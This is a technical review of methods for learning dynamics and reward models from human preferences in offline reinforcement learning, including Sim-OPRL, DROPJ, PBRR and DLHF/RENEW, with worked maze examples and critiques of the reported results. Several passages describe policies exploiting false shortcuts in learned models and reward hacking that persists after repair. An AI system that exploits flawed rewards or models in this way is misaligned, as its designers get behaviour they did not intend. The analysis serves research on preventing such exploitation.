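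1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the recordings. The uncertainty u(s, a) is the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, scaled by the highest possible return.
2. Train an ensemble of reward models on the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward model Rᵢ, train a policy in the learned dynamics to maximise Rᵢ(s, a) − λ·u(s, a).
4. Roll out these policies and find two rollouts, from different policies, for which the reward models disagree most about which one a person would prefer.
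5. Ask for the preference, add the answer to the data and go back to step 2.

Once it has used all its questions, Sim-OPRL trains a final policy on the average learned reward, with penalties for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

Step 3 makes the method pessimistic about dynamics by discouraging policies from entering uncertain regions. The method is also optimistic about rewards, because it considers every policy that would be best under some reward function that fits the answers so far. Suppose three reward models give rollout A a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of being preferred to rollout B. These chances differ by up to 70 percentage points, so this pair makes a much better question than one where the chances are 95%, 92% and 90%.

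Pace and colleagues compared Sim-OPRL with OPRL, which collects preferences on pairs of recorded trajectories (here, the pairs with the most uncertain answers), and with PbOP, which collects preferences on new rollouts in the real environment. They counted how many answers each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Environment | Recorded trajectories (OPRL) | Imagined rollouts (Sim-OPRL) | Real rollouts (PbOP) |
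|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP (a small test problem) | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Learning from imagined rollouts took fewer answers than learning from recorded ones in every environment, and the 95% confidence intervals over six runs never overlapped. Imagined rollouts can show better behaviour than the recordings, so fewer questions are about behaviour that no good policy would choose. Pace and colleagues also see an advantage for medicine, where experts could compare synthetic patients instead of real records. On the sepsis task, PbOP took a third as many answers as learning from imagined rollouts, partly because its real rollouts also improved the dynamics model.

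In Sim-OPRL, no number of answers improves the dynamics model. Let ε_T be the return that a policy would lose because of errors in the dynamics, even if the designer knew the true reward. Pace and colleagues show that the number of answers needed to get within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

If the target is 20 points and the loss from the dynamics, ε_T, is 10, the denominator is 100. If ε_T is 15, the denominator is 25, so the person has to answer four times as many questions. If ε_T is 20, the formula gives no finite number. ε_T isn't a strict lower limit, since a wrong model can still produce a good policy by luck, but the person's answers don't reduce it.

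The penalty in step 3 makes impossible rollouts less common. In the Star MDP, returns fell when Pace and colleagues removed it from either the question rollouts or the final policy. But the penalty misses errors that every network shares, such as a false opening in the maze wall. The policies in step 3 have also trained in the model, so they have probably found its false shortcuts, and both rollouts in a question may use the same one. Sim-OPRL accepts only a preference for one rollout or the other, so a person who sees two impossible rollouts still has to pick one, and that answer trains the reward models like any other.

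### Preferences with reasons

Kazantzidis and colleagues' own method, DROPJ, replaces ReQueST's search with a person who drives in the learned world model. They first recorded 600 episodes of the racing game, including some deliberate mistakes, and fitted the model to them. A person then drove in this model for about five minutes, sometimes leaving the road on purpose. DROPJ cut these drives into 20-step clips and showed the person random pairs. For each pair, the person said whether each clip was safe and, if both were, which was better.

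The reasons change the reward model's target. If only one clip is safe, the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring it should be 1. If both are safe, the probability for the better clip should be 0.75, and ties and pairs of unsafe clips get 0.5. The model meets a target of 0.75 by scoring the better clip log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other, but it never fully reaches a target of 1, so training keeps widening the gap.

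Kazantzidis and colleagues show that, when the reward model rates the options equally, a safety answer changes its scores twice as much as an ordinary answer. They present this as a proof that the learned reward prioritises safety, but that also depends on the mix of answers and on how well the reward model generalises.

The results support the claim in this game. With 500 answers, which took about 66 minutes, the car drove on the grass significantly less than it did after training on preferences without reasons. It also scored significantly lower than the version that allowed ties but did not ask for reasons, because it slowed down for corners. These comparisons used ten test drives per method and one person's answers. When a second person repeated the labelling, the car scored 2,086 on average and never touched the grass. A standard algorithm that trained in the real game with the true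 reward scored about 2,800, but spent roughly 50,000 training steps on the grass.

DROPJ lets people skip a pair of clips when the model has hallucinated or the answer is otherwise unclear. Both people skipped 172 of the 600 pairs they saw, and one of them skipped another 38. Kazantzidis and colleagues collected more answers in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars, partly because its model hallucinated more and people skipped more pairs. Skipping keeps bad clips from distorting the reward, but it discards the person's judgement that something in the clip was wrong. The error stays in the dynamics model, and the reward model has to extrapolate to the hallucinated states.

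The car still drove well, perhaps because its planner had little opportunity to exploit the model. The planner compared only 15 sequences of actions, some preset and others random combinations of simple manoeuvres. Each sequence was 15 steps long, and the car carried out the first four steps of the best one before the planner started again from the real state. A policy that trains for thousands of updates in the same model has many more chances to exploit an error. Kazantzidis and colleagues still suspect that poor predictions of the kerb caused a few of the remaining trips onto the grass in the harder game.

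Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid impossible clips by collecting preferences only between recorded trajectories. People therefore never see the rollouts imagined by their algorithm, MCP, and cannot point out impossible ones. MCP trains a policy against the reward function and dynamics that make it look worst relative to a reference such as the recorded behaviour, with a penalty on models that fit the data less well. They prove that, after enough training, the policy's shortfall against any policy that the data cover has an upper bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of compared pairs. The bound also contains a factor for how much larger the model's error is on states visited during training than on the recorded data, so the guarantee can be weak if training drifts into poorly covered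 states. On eight simulated robot tasks, MCP had the best average rank of six methods, but with 500 preferences it succeeded at a sweeping task only 11% of the time, compared with 87% for a simpler baseline.

### Realism as a score

Realism preferences can also train a reward model that scores how plausible behaviour looks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two earlier projects of this kind. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) used pilots' preferences to tune a model of how aircraft encounter one another. Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on licensed drivers' preferences and used it to make simulated traffic more realistic. Both projects changed how a simulation behaved by using preferences to train a reward for the simulated traffic, not a model that predicts the next state. Both also relied on experts in their fields.

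In offline learning, such a score could work with a dynamics model that stays fixed. Let F(s, a, s′) be a realism score trained on comparisons of single transitions. The penalised reward is then

r̃ = r − λ · max(0, c − F(s, a, s′))

where c is the lowest score that counts as realistic. Comparisons determine only differences between scores, so F has no natural zero and the designer has to choose c. The recordings can help, because every recorded transition really happened. One option is to set c so that 99% of them score above it.

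In the maze, the crossing is the shortcut's second move, so a penalty p lowers the shortcut's return to 0.81 − 0.9p. Any p above about 0.31 makes the route around the wall better. Unlike MOPO's penalty, this one does not depend on disagreement within the ensemble, so it could stop the robot from taking the shortcut even if every network predicted that the way was open.

A designer could also filter out transitions that score below c. Stopping the rollout just after the crossing would leave the crossing in the training data. The Bellman update would still use the value of the cell beyond the wall, so the shortcut would look as good as before. Deleting the crossing leaves the value of that push untrained, and a neural network might overestimate it. It is safer to replace the false next state with a HALT state with value zero, as in MOReL, so that training gives the push a low value.

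A score for transitions can also be learned from the recorded data, as MOREC does in *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models*. This needs no human answers, but in the maze the data contain no attempt to push through the wall, so the score has to extrapolate there, just as the dynamics model does. It might extrapolate better, but a person can supply evidence about the wall that the data lack.

### What happens instead

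Penalising a false transition is enough at the wall, where the robot has a better route, but not when the robot needs the action whose outcome the model gets wrong. Suppose the recordings lack the move through the gap in the bottom row, and every network predicts that this move takes the robot straight to G, but the model is otherwise correct, including at the wall. The imagined route takes four moves and has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73.

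People would reject the jump as unrealistic. But every real route to G goes through the gap, so a penalty above 1 makes it better for the robot never to try to reach G. The robot then gets no reward, although the real route is worth 0.53. The person who rejected the jump probably knows that the robot would move one cell to the right, but the penalty can't convey this.

A partial solution would be to sample several possible next states, for example one from each network, and keep the one with the highest realism score. The rollout can then continue correctly if one network predicts a move of one cell. If every network predicts the jump, none of the options is correct.

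Selecting the most realistic outcome can also make the model's predictions too optimistic. The slippery floor in the gap actually leaves the robot in place one time in ten, but a person may find an ordinary step more plausible than a slip. A filter that always keeps the more plausible outcome would then remove the slips from the predictions.

### Shortcuts that the score misses

The realism score is also learned, so a policy can exploit its errors too. Suppose people compared only rollouts that crossed the wall in the top row, and the score does not generalise to the middle row. Once the penalty rules out the top-row shortcut, the robot can still learn to move down one row, pass through the wall there and go back up to G. This route takes five moves and has a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which is still higher than the return of the real route.

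A small failure rate can be enough. If a larger model contains 20 profitable false shortcuts and the score catches each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The obvious response is to retrain the policy, show people its new rollouts and update the score. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses a similar loop for rewards, called preference-based reward repair (PBRR). PBRR starts with a hand-written reward function and learns a correction g(s, a, s′) to add to it. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and collects preferences between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre, so the comparisons focus on behavior the current reward encourages.

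The training loss also influences which trajectory's reward is corrected. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a trajectory that people reject and 4 to the one they prefer. Either lowering the 10 or raising the 4 could fix the ranking. PBRR tends to lower the 10, because its loss discourages changes to the preferred trajectory and to pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. It relaxes both restrictions over time, in case the original reward was too low somewhere.

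PBRR matched or beat every baseline by the end of training in four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, controlling highway traffic and watering tomatoes. The baselines included methods that learn a reward from scratch and others that correct an existing one. PBRR's policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. Each result is an average over only three training runs. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments did not test PBRR with human preferences.

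Repeated correction did not make the reward safe to optimise indefinitely. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired insulin reward for longer than during the repair, their performance eventually got worse. A realism score that had worked well during its own training could fail in the same way.

PBRR also addressed an easier problem than repairing a dynamics model. Its trajectories came from the tasks' own simulators, where the transitions were correct and only the reward was wrong, so changing the reward was enough. In the maze with the false jump to G, the reward is already correct, and the robot needs the model to predict the next cell.

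## Training the dynamics model on comparisons of realism

A person's answer can correct the false jump to G only if it changes the model's prediction for that move. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore train the dynamics model itself on the answers, a method they call Dynamics Learning from Human Feedback (DLHF). To their knowledge, it is the first method that learns dynamics directly from preferences. DLHF uses the Bradley-Terry formula from ordinary reward learning, but scores each rollout by its probability under the dynamics model.

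### From probabilities to a loss

The score of a segment σ with H steps is its log-likelihood:

ℓ(σ) = log P̂(s₁ | s₀, a₀) + log P̂(s₂ | s₁, a₁) + … + log P̂(s_H | s_{H−1}, a_{H−1})

The chance that a person finds A more realistic than B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))))

and the loss for each answer is again the negative logarithm of its probability. If each segment is a single transition, and the model gives the two outcomes probabilities p_A and p_B, the formula simplifies to

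P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Suppose the robot pushes against the maze wall, and the model gives "stays put" a probability of 0.3 and "passes through" a probability of 0.7. A person picks "stays put" as more realistic, so the loss is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. Maximum-likelihood training on a recording of the robot staying put would give the same loss and gradient. When there are only two possible outcomes, the two probabilities always sum to 1, so a correct comparison gives the same training signal as a real trial.

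The probability has to move quite far before the robot changes its route, because a robot that fails to get through can push again. If the model lets it through with probability p on each push, the shortcut has an imagined return of

0.81p / (0.1 + 0.9p)

which exceeds the 0.53 for going around whenever p is above about 0.16. Training therefore has to reduce "passes through" from 0.7 to less than 0.16.

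### What a third outcome changes

Now suppose the model also assigns some probability to the push sending the robot straight to G, and the person still compares only the first two outcomes.

| | Stays put | Passes through | Jumps to G | DLHF loss | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| After training on the answer | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
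| Another model that fits the answer | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 4.71 |

Gradient descent reaches the second row if the model has one adjustable score per outcome and training stops when the first two probabilities are in a ratio of 9 to 1. The jump still has a probability of 0.40, so the robot would keep pushing. The third row has the same ratio, and therefore the same DLHF loss, even though that model is almost certain of the jump. The answer constrains only the ratio between the two outcomes in the pair, whereas a recording of the true outcome favors it over every other outcome.

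Bhamidipaty and colleagues remark that DLHF is effectively "a diluted form of supervised learning" when the judge is a program with access to the true dynamics. The program can compute the right answer but outputs only which of two options is closer to it.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for language models trained on preferences in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one comparison, some models that minimise the loss give nearly all their probability to responses nobody compared. In a dynamics model, more questions about the jump would fix the problem in the table. If the options are sampled from the model, a false outcome with a high probability is likely to be among them.

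One drawback of sampling both options from the model is that a pair can contrast the true outcome with a false one only if the model sometimes predicts the true one. If the model gives the robot a 0.3 probability of staying put and a 0.7 probability of passing through the wall, 42% of pairs show one of each. If the probability of staying put is 0.01, only about 2% do, and in almost all the rest, both options show the robot passing through the wall. The person then has no useful choice to make in the cases where the model is most confidently wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also describe pairing the model's rollout with one from the true dynamics, which puts the right outcome in every pair. But a designer who could produce such rollouts could train the model on them directly.

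### Random outcomes

The wall always stops the robot, so the model is right to give that outcome a probability near 1, but doing the same would be a mistake where outcomes are random. If a judge compares the same two outcomes many times, the DLHF loss is lowest when p_A / (p_A + p_B) equals the share of answers that favour A. The model therefore learns how often the judge picks an outcome, which may differ from how often that outcome happens.

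On the slippery floor, where the robot slips one time in ten, a judge who always picks the likelier outcome never picks the slip. Training keeps pushing the slip's probability towards 0, so slips disappear from the model, as they would with a realism filter. A policy trained in that model would have no incentive to avoid a ledge beside the slippery cell. This follows from the formula, but the DLHF experiments did not test it.

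Gaussian models have the same tendency. Suppose the true next position and the model's mean are both 5.0, and the judge picks 5.1 over 5.3. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.2, the scores differ by 1 and the loss is 0.31. Halving the standard deviation makes them differ by 4 and cuts the loss to 0.02. As long as the mean is right and the judge always picks the closer option, narrowing the prediction keeps lowering the loss. In the Gaussian model that Bhamidipaty and colleagues use, the standard deviations depend on the action but not on the state, so narrowing them in states where the model is accurate also narrows them in states where it isn't. MOPO's penalty, which uses the predicted standard deviation, would shrink as well.

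One possible remedy is to limit how far training separates the two options. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) trains language models on preferences that always go the same way, with a loss that is lowest at a fixed gap between the two log-probabilities and rises if the gap widens further. On the slippery floor, a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, would give the correct 9 to 1 ratio. But the correct gap varies between transitions, and a designer who already knew it for each one would not need the comparisons.

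Human mistakes push the model the other way. If a person answers at random 10% of the time, they will say that the robot passes through the wall in about 5% of comparisons, and the model will settle on a 5% chance of passing through. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this when they trained reward models by assuming a 10% chance of a random answer. The same correction for DLHF would be

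P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 · p_A / (p_A + p_B)

With the correction for random answers, a 95% preference for staying put matches a probability of 1 in the model. This correction works only if the assumed rate of random answers is about right.

### A judge who sees what happened

Another kind of judge sees the outcome of a real trial and picks whichever option is closer to it. On the slippery floor, this judge would pick the move 90% of the time, and the model would learn the right probabilities. With more than two outcomes, the learned probabilities can be badly wrong.

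In 2048, a puzzle in which numbered tiles slide and merge on a 4 × 4 grid, a new tile appears in a random empty cell after each valid move. Suppose there are eight empty cells and the new tile always has the same number. A prediction with the new tile in the wrong place gets two cells wrong, because one tile is missing and another should not be there. A prediction with no new tile shows an impossible board but gets only one cell wrong. If the prediction with fewer wrong cells wins each comparison, the impossible board beats any given possible board seven times out of eight on average. To fit these comparisons, the model has to make the impossible board seven times as probable as each of the eight possible boards, which gives it a probability of 7/15, or 47%.

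*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) measured this effect with the same loss that DLHF uses for single transitions. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it should not touch. The result depends on friction, delay and a small position error, all hidden from the language model. Running all 80 combinations of these values gives the exact probability of each of 12 outcomes. A small language model first learned these probabilities from text descriptions, and its estimates of the chance of an accident were off by only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts.

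Shi and colleagues then continued training on comparisons from a truthful judge of this second kind. The model moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs. More comparisons did not reduce this misplaced probability, which was 33 points with 16 comparisons per situation, at least 38 with 64 or more, and 38 when training used the exact average over all possible comparisons. Before training, they had calculated that the loss would be lowest with 38 points misplaced.

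The comparisons contained enough information to train a model that gave almost no probability to outcomes that never occurred. Doing so took a different loss, based on the likelihood of each answer under the judge's known rule. That loss requires knowing the rule exactly, which nobody does for a person. The distortion made the model less certain rather than more, so the direction of the error depends on how the judge answers. A person comparing two imagined rollouts has no real trial to look at, and so is probably more like the first judge.

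The effect on the robot's decisions depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. Some of it went to physically impossible accidents, and the robot then wrongly refused to push in about 13% of all training situations, compared with 1.7% before. Choosing a new risk threshold removed the loss in average performance, but that required knowing the true outcomes. Without the impossible accidents, average performance fell by less than one percentage point. These results come from one task, one language model and one judge, so they show that the distortion can happen but not how large it would be elsewhere.

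### No link to the earlier model

Training on an answer about the wall also changes the model's predictions elsewhere, because a neural network uses the same weights for every state. The DLHF loss does not discourage those changes.

The closest method for language models does contain something of the kind. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, people compare two responses and the answers train the language model without a separate reward model. The difference in scores is

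β · [ log(p_A / p_A,ref) − log(p_B / p_B,ref) ]

where the "ref" probabilities come from a frozen copy of the model, usually from before preference training. DPO therefore scores a response by how much more probable it has become. A larger β means that a smaller change is enough to fit an answer. Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from an objective that rewards preferred responses and penalises distance from the frozen copy. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, it reduces to the DLHF formula for single transitions.

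At the wall, the original model gives staying put a probability of 0.3. For the formula to predict the person's answer with 90% confidence, DLHF has to raise that probability to 0.90, while DPO has to raise it to 0.79 with β = 1 and only to 0.40 with β = 5. The frozen copy would protect correct predictions elsewhere, but it would also slow the correction of the false one because it contains the same error.

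Changing β would not prevent overconfidence either. Fisch and colleagues prove that, if every pair appears once and no response appears in two pairs, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's goes to infinity for any β. The value of β affects only how fast this happens.

Language-model researchers also add a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred response. Without it, preference training can lower that probability, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the extra term never pushes the preferred response's log-probability down. Adding such a term to DLHF would be risky, because the preferred transition may also be wrong, only less so than the rejected one. Applying the term to the original recordings would be safer, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues assume that the designer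 no longer has those for training, since they may be proprietary, private or too large. Another option, which they did not test, is to penalise changes from the original model's predictions in states where it was confident, though this would also preserve the mistakes it was confident about.

### Which step was wrong

With longer segments, a person judges a whole rollout, and the loss treats all its steps alike. If the model gives each legal move a probability of 0.9 and the wall crossing 0.7, the three-step shortcut has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.57, and the seven-step legal route has a probability of 0.9⁷ = 0.48. The formula gives the legal route only a 46% chance of being preferred, partly because each extra step lowers its score.

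When the person picks the legal route, training raises the log-probability of all seven of its steps and lowers that of all three steps in the shortcut, even though two of those three were correct. The log-probability of those two can recover, because the same moves also appear in rollouts that people prefer, but this takes more comparisons.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues avoid the problem by using single transitions in all their experiments. This also stops errors from building up during a rollout and making the comparison hard to judge. They acknowledge that longer segments may be necessary where a single step changes little. People may also give better answers about longer segments, at least when the answers are used to learn rewards. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips nearly as quickly as single states, and that the answers were much more helpful.

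Even one predicted transition can contain several errors. In the grid puzzles, the model predicts the contents of each cell. If one predicted board has two wrong cells and another has three, the judge picks the one with two. Training can then make those two wrong predictions more probable, along with the correct ones.

### Learning from a million answers

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested whether the loss works at all by training models from scratch under very favourable conditions. The judge was a *synthetic oracle*, a program that compares each option with the true next state and picks the one with the smaller total difference. It never makes a mistake, and it can rank two wrong predictions that a person might find equally absurd.

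The test environments were four small puzzles: a maze, 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with 24 numbered tiles and one empty cell, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. The baseline was the same kind of model trained by ordinary supervised learning on 1,000 random transitions. The table gives the average error on test transitions over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

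| Environment | 1,000 real transitions | 1 million preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 ± 0.0001 | 0.0001 ± 0.0000 |
| Sliding tile, 5 × 5 | 0.6622 ± 0.0347 | 0.0105 ± 0.0023 |
| Sokoban | 0.0198 ± 0.0018 | 0.0181 ± 0.0016 |
| 2048 | 1.2063 ± 0.0121 | 1.2024 ± 0.0452 |

Preferences alone can teach a model the rules of simple puzzles. After 1,000 labels, the predicted boards were recognisable but wrong. After a million, the examples that Bhamidipaty and colleagues show matched the true boards.

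On the sliding-tile puzzle, the model trained on preferences had an error about 63 times lower than the supervised model's, but it was trained with far more information. The oracle consulted the true next state for every label, up to a million times, while the supervised model saw only 1,000 transitions. A fair test of the two kinds of training would give both the same number of true outcomes. On Sokoban, the confidence intervals overlap, so a million labels did about as well as 1,000 transitions. The need for so many labels is unsurprising, because a label chooses between two options and so carries at most one bit of information, while a recorded transition shows the contents of every cell.

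The two methods also tied on 2048, where both had much larger errors than on Sokoban or the maze. Even a perfect model would have some error on 2048, because each new tile appears in a random empty cell. It is impossible to tell from the average error whether either model learned the right probabilities for the new tile, or whether DLHF distorts them.

### Two continuous tasks

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also tried two standard control problems whose states are lists of continuous numbers. In MountainCar, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. Supervised training reached a mean squared error of 0.00003 and DLHF reached 0.00013, about four times as high, but both are close to zero.

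In Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing its free end above a line. The errors were 15.63 for supervised training and 15.66 for DLHF. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as matching performance, but both models are poor. According to Farama's *Acrobot*, the documentation for a widely used version of the task, four of the six numbers in the state always lie between −1 and 1. The other two are rotation speeds, with limits of about ±12.6 and ±28.3. If the reported error is the average squared error over all six numbers, the squared errors add up to about 94 per prediction. If the predictions stay within range, the first four numbers can contribute at most 16 of that, so the rotation speeds must typically be off by 6 or more, and a planner could hardly rely on either model.

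Comparisons are less informative when states are continuous, because both options come from the same Gaussian and tend to fall close to its mean. The oracle can still identify the more realistic one, but the model learns little from its answer. Many of these pairs would look identical to a person.

### The time it would take people

Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips of a robot or a video game. At five seconds each, one person gets through 720 comparisons an hour, and a million take

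1,000,000 × 5 / 3,600 ≈ 1,390 hours

or about 35 working weeks of 40 hours. At three seconds each, it would still take 830 hours. Their own experiments needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, but those answers trained a reward model, which outputs one number instead of a whole next state.

Five seconds may also be too optimistic for some of these puzzles. A person can see a robot pass through a wall in a moment, but finding the one misplaced number on two boards of 25 cells could take much longer. On Sokoban, that work would produce a model about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded moves, which a person could make in under an hour and a half at five seconds per move.

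## Directing the questions to uncertain transitions

Naive DLHF picks the starting states for its questions uniformly at random, so many questions are about transitions that the model already predicts correctly. If the model gives the right outcome a probability of 0.99, two samples from it are both right about 98% of the time, and comparing two identical predictions doesn't improve the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask mostly about states where the networks in an ensemble disagree, and they call this version RENEW ("Repairing ExploitatioN with Elicited World-model preferences").

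### One round of questions

RENEW starts from a pretrained dynamics model, which in these experiments is an ensemble of three networks, and spreads its budget of questions over several rounds. Each round has five steps:

1. Measure how much the networks disagree about each action in each available starting state, and average this over the actions.
2. Draw starting states with probability proportional to that average.
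3. Pick a random action for each state and sample K possible next states from the model.
4. Ask the judge which of the K is most plausible, and pair the winner with each of the others. This gives K − 1 preference labels.
5. Finetune the model on these labels with the DLHF loss, then go back to step 1 with the updated model.

If the average disagreement is 0.3 in one maze cell and 0.1 in another, RENEW directs three times as many questions to the first. Once the networks' predictions agree for that cell, later rounds focus on other cells.

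The choice of action is less focused. Suppose the networks disagree by 0.4 about pushing right at the wall but agree completely about the other three moves from the same cell. The cell's average is then 0.1, and three out of four questions about it concern moves the networks already agree on. Drawing state-action pairs in proportion to the networks' disagreement about each pair would avoid this. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention other selection rules, such as keeping only the most uncertain states, but report no comparison.

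RENEW needs the model, a judge and valid starting states. In the experiments, the states come from the pretraining data, but the finetuning never uses the recorded outcomes, and states from the beginning of an episode would also work. RENEW needs no rewards, demonstrations or real trials, so a designer could use it on a model whose training data is private. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) addresses the same allocation problem for designers who can run real trials, studying where those trials would most improve the model.

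### Finetuning with 100,000 labels

All the evidence on RENEW comes from the original paper. No independent replication, follow-up study or peer-reviewed version appears to have come out by early October 2026.

In the first experiment, RENEW and naive DLHF used the same pretrained models, 100,000 labels each, and K = 2. They differed only in how they chose starting states. The judge was the error-free program from the earlier experiments. The table shows the average error on test transitions over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

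| Environment | Pretrained | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding tile, 3 × 3 | 1.320 ± 0.051 | 0.419 ± 0.122 | 0.207 ± 0.079 |
| Sliding tile, 5 × 5 | 3.966 ± 0.103 | 1.819 ± 0.037 | 1.689 ± 0.107 |
| Sokoban | 0.0377 ± 0.0012 | 0.0428 ± 0.0016 | 0.0257 ± 0.0025 |
| Maze, 5 × 5 | 0.0233 ± 0.0033 | 0.0019 ± 0.0006 | 0.0018 ± 0.0006 |
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0060 ± 0.0005 | 0.0001 ± 0.0000 | 0.0001 ± 0.0000 |

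RENEW halved the remaining error on the small sliding puzzle, although the two intervals nearly overlap. On the larger puzzle, its error was 7% lower, and the intervals overlap. It made no difference on the mazes, because 100,000 labels removed nearly all the error however the questions were chosen.

Recorded data would probably have been much more valuable than labels. On the 5 × 5 sliding puzzle, RENEW used a pretrained model and 100,000 labels, yet its error was about two and a half times that of the earlier models trained from scratch on 1,000 real transitions. With the same advantages, its error was about 30% higher than theirs on Sokoban, and it did better only on the 10 × 10 maze.

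The benefit of directing the questions is clearest in Sokoban, where uniform questions made the pretrained model 14% worse and RENEW cut its error by 32%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe the first result as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new makes a network lose what it had learned. They suggest that uniform questions lead to updates from inaccurate imagined transitions, which overwrite correct predictions, and that RENEW avoids this by directing questions to where the model is probably already wrong.

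This explanation is plausible but incomplete. RENEW also trains on imagined transitions, drawn from the states where they are least reliable. The damage to correct predictions could instead come through the weights that all states share. One way to find out would be to track separately the transitions that the pretrained model got right and those it got wrong. The paper does this for a single maze, where questions chosen uniformly corrected some transitions and made a few others wrong.

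### Mazes with 1,600 labels

In the second experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained each network on 500 recorded maze transitions and then finetuned the ensemble on only 1,600 labels, over three rounds with K = 4. The table shows the percentage of transitions predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs. The second column is the number of cells times the four moves.

| Maze | Cell-action pairs, at most | Labels per pair | Pretrained | Uniform questions | RENEW |
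|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 16 | 83.8 ± 3.6 | 89.7 ± 3.5 | 96.5 ± 1.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 400 | 4 | 87.6 ± 2.1 | 93.2 ± 2.4 | 97.2 ± 1.4 |
| 15 × 15 | 900 | 1.8 | 87.8 ± 2.8 | 92.3 ± 1.7 | 94.4 ± 1.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 1,600 | 1 | 87.9 ± 2.0 | 93.2 ± 2.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 |

RENEW had the higher average at every size. The intervals are separate for the two smaller mazes and overlap for the two larger ones. In the 10 × 10 mazes, RENEW reduced the share of wrong transitions from 12.4% to 2.8%, compared with 6.8% for uniform questions.

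The budget of 1,600 labels is large for these mazes, though far smaller than the million labels of the earlier experiment. A 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 cell-action pairs, so the budget allows at least four labels per pair. Someone could give the model the correct next cell for every pair with 400 answers. If the accuracy covers all 400 pairs, RENEW corrected about 38 more transitions than it broke, which works out to about 42 labels per net correction.

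RENEW's lead also shrinks as the maze grows, from 6.8 percentage points to 4.0, 2.1 and 1.7. This trend is discouraging because choosing the right questions should matter most when there are too few to cover everything. Even the largest maze had a label for every pair, while a robot has far more possible transitions than any person could label. Four maze sizes with overlapping intervals can't establish the trend, though. A fairer test would keep the number of labels per pair constant.

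The paper illustrates the experiment with one 10 × 10 maze, where accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.6% with uniform questions and to 99.1% with RENEW. RENEW's lead of 10.5 points in this maze is much larger than its average lead of 4 points across mazes of this size.

### Where directing the questions did not help

RENEW had no clear advantage when the models started untrained. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch on 10,000 labels in three environments, with five values of K between 2 and 8. RENEW had the lower error in four of the 15 comparisons, uniform questions had the lower error in eight, and three were equal. The intervals overlapped in all 15. They suggest that an untrained model is about equally uncertain everywhere, so RENEW has no particular transitions to direct the questions to. They leave this to future work.

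On the two continuous control tasks, uniform questions did better at K = 2. The models were first trained on five random transitions, and each method then used 100,000 labels. The errors below are averages over ten runs.

| Task | K | Before | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 0.0162 ± 0.0066 | 0.0004 ± 0.0002 | 0.0050 ± 0.0047 |
| MountainCar | 8 | 0.0162 ± 0.0066 | 0.0306 ± 0.0589 | 0.0164 ± 0.0082 |
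| Acrobot | 2 | 39.48 ± 2.03 | 15.09 ± 0.81 | 18.59 ± 2.13 |
| Acrobot | 8 | 39.48 ± 2.03 | 35.98 ± 0.69 | 26.28 ± 1.48 |

The differences on Acrobot are too large for chance to explain easily, while the MountainCar intervals overlap at both values of K. RENEW was well ahead on Acrobot at K = 8, but every K = 8 result was worse than the K = 2 results for the same task, so a designer free to choose K would choose 2 and ask uniform questions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that uniform questions cover such small state spaces well, and that disagreement is a noisier guide to error when states are continuous. Five transitions also leave a model nearly untrained, which is not really the situation RENEW was designed for.

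The paper also cites these tasks as evidence of forgetting, stating that uniform questions at K = 8 made both models worse. In its figures, however, the error on Acrobot fell from 39.48 to 35.98. The average error on MountainCar rose, but its interval is so wide that it extends below zero. The evidence that RENEW prevents forgetting therefore comes mainly from Sokoban.

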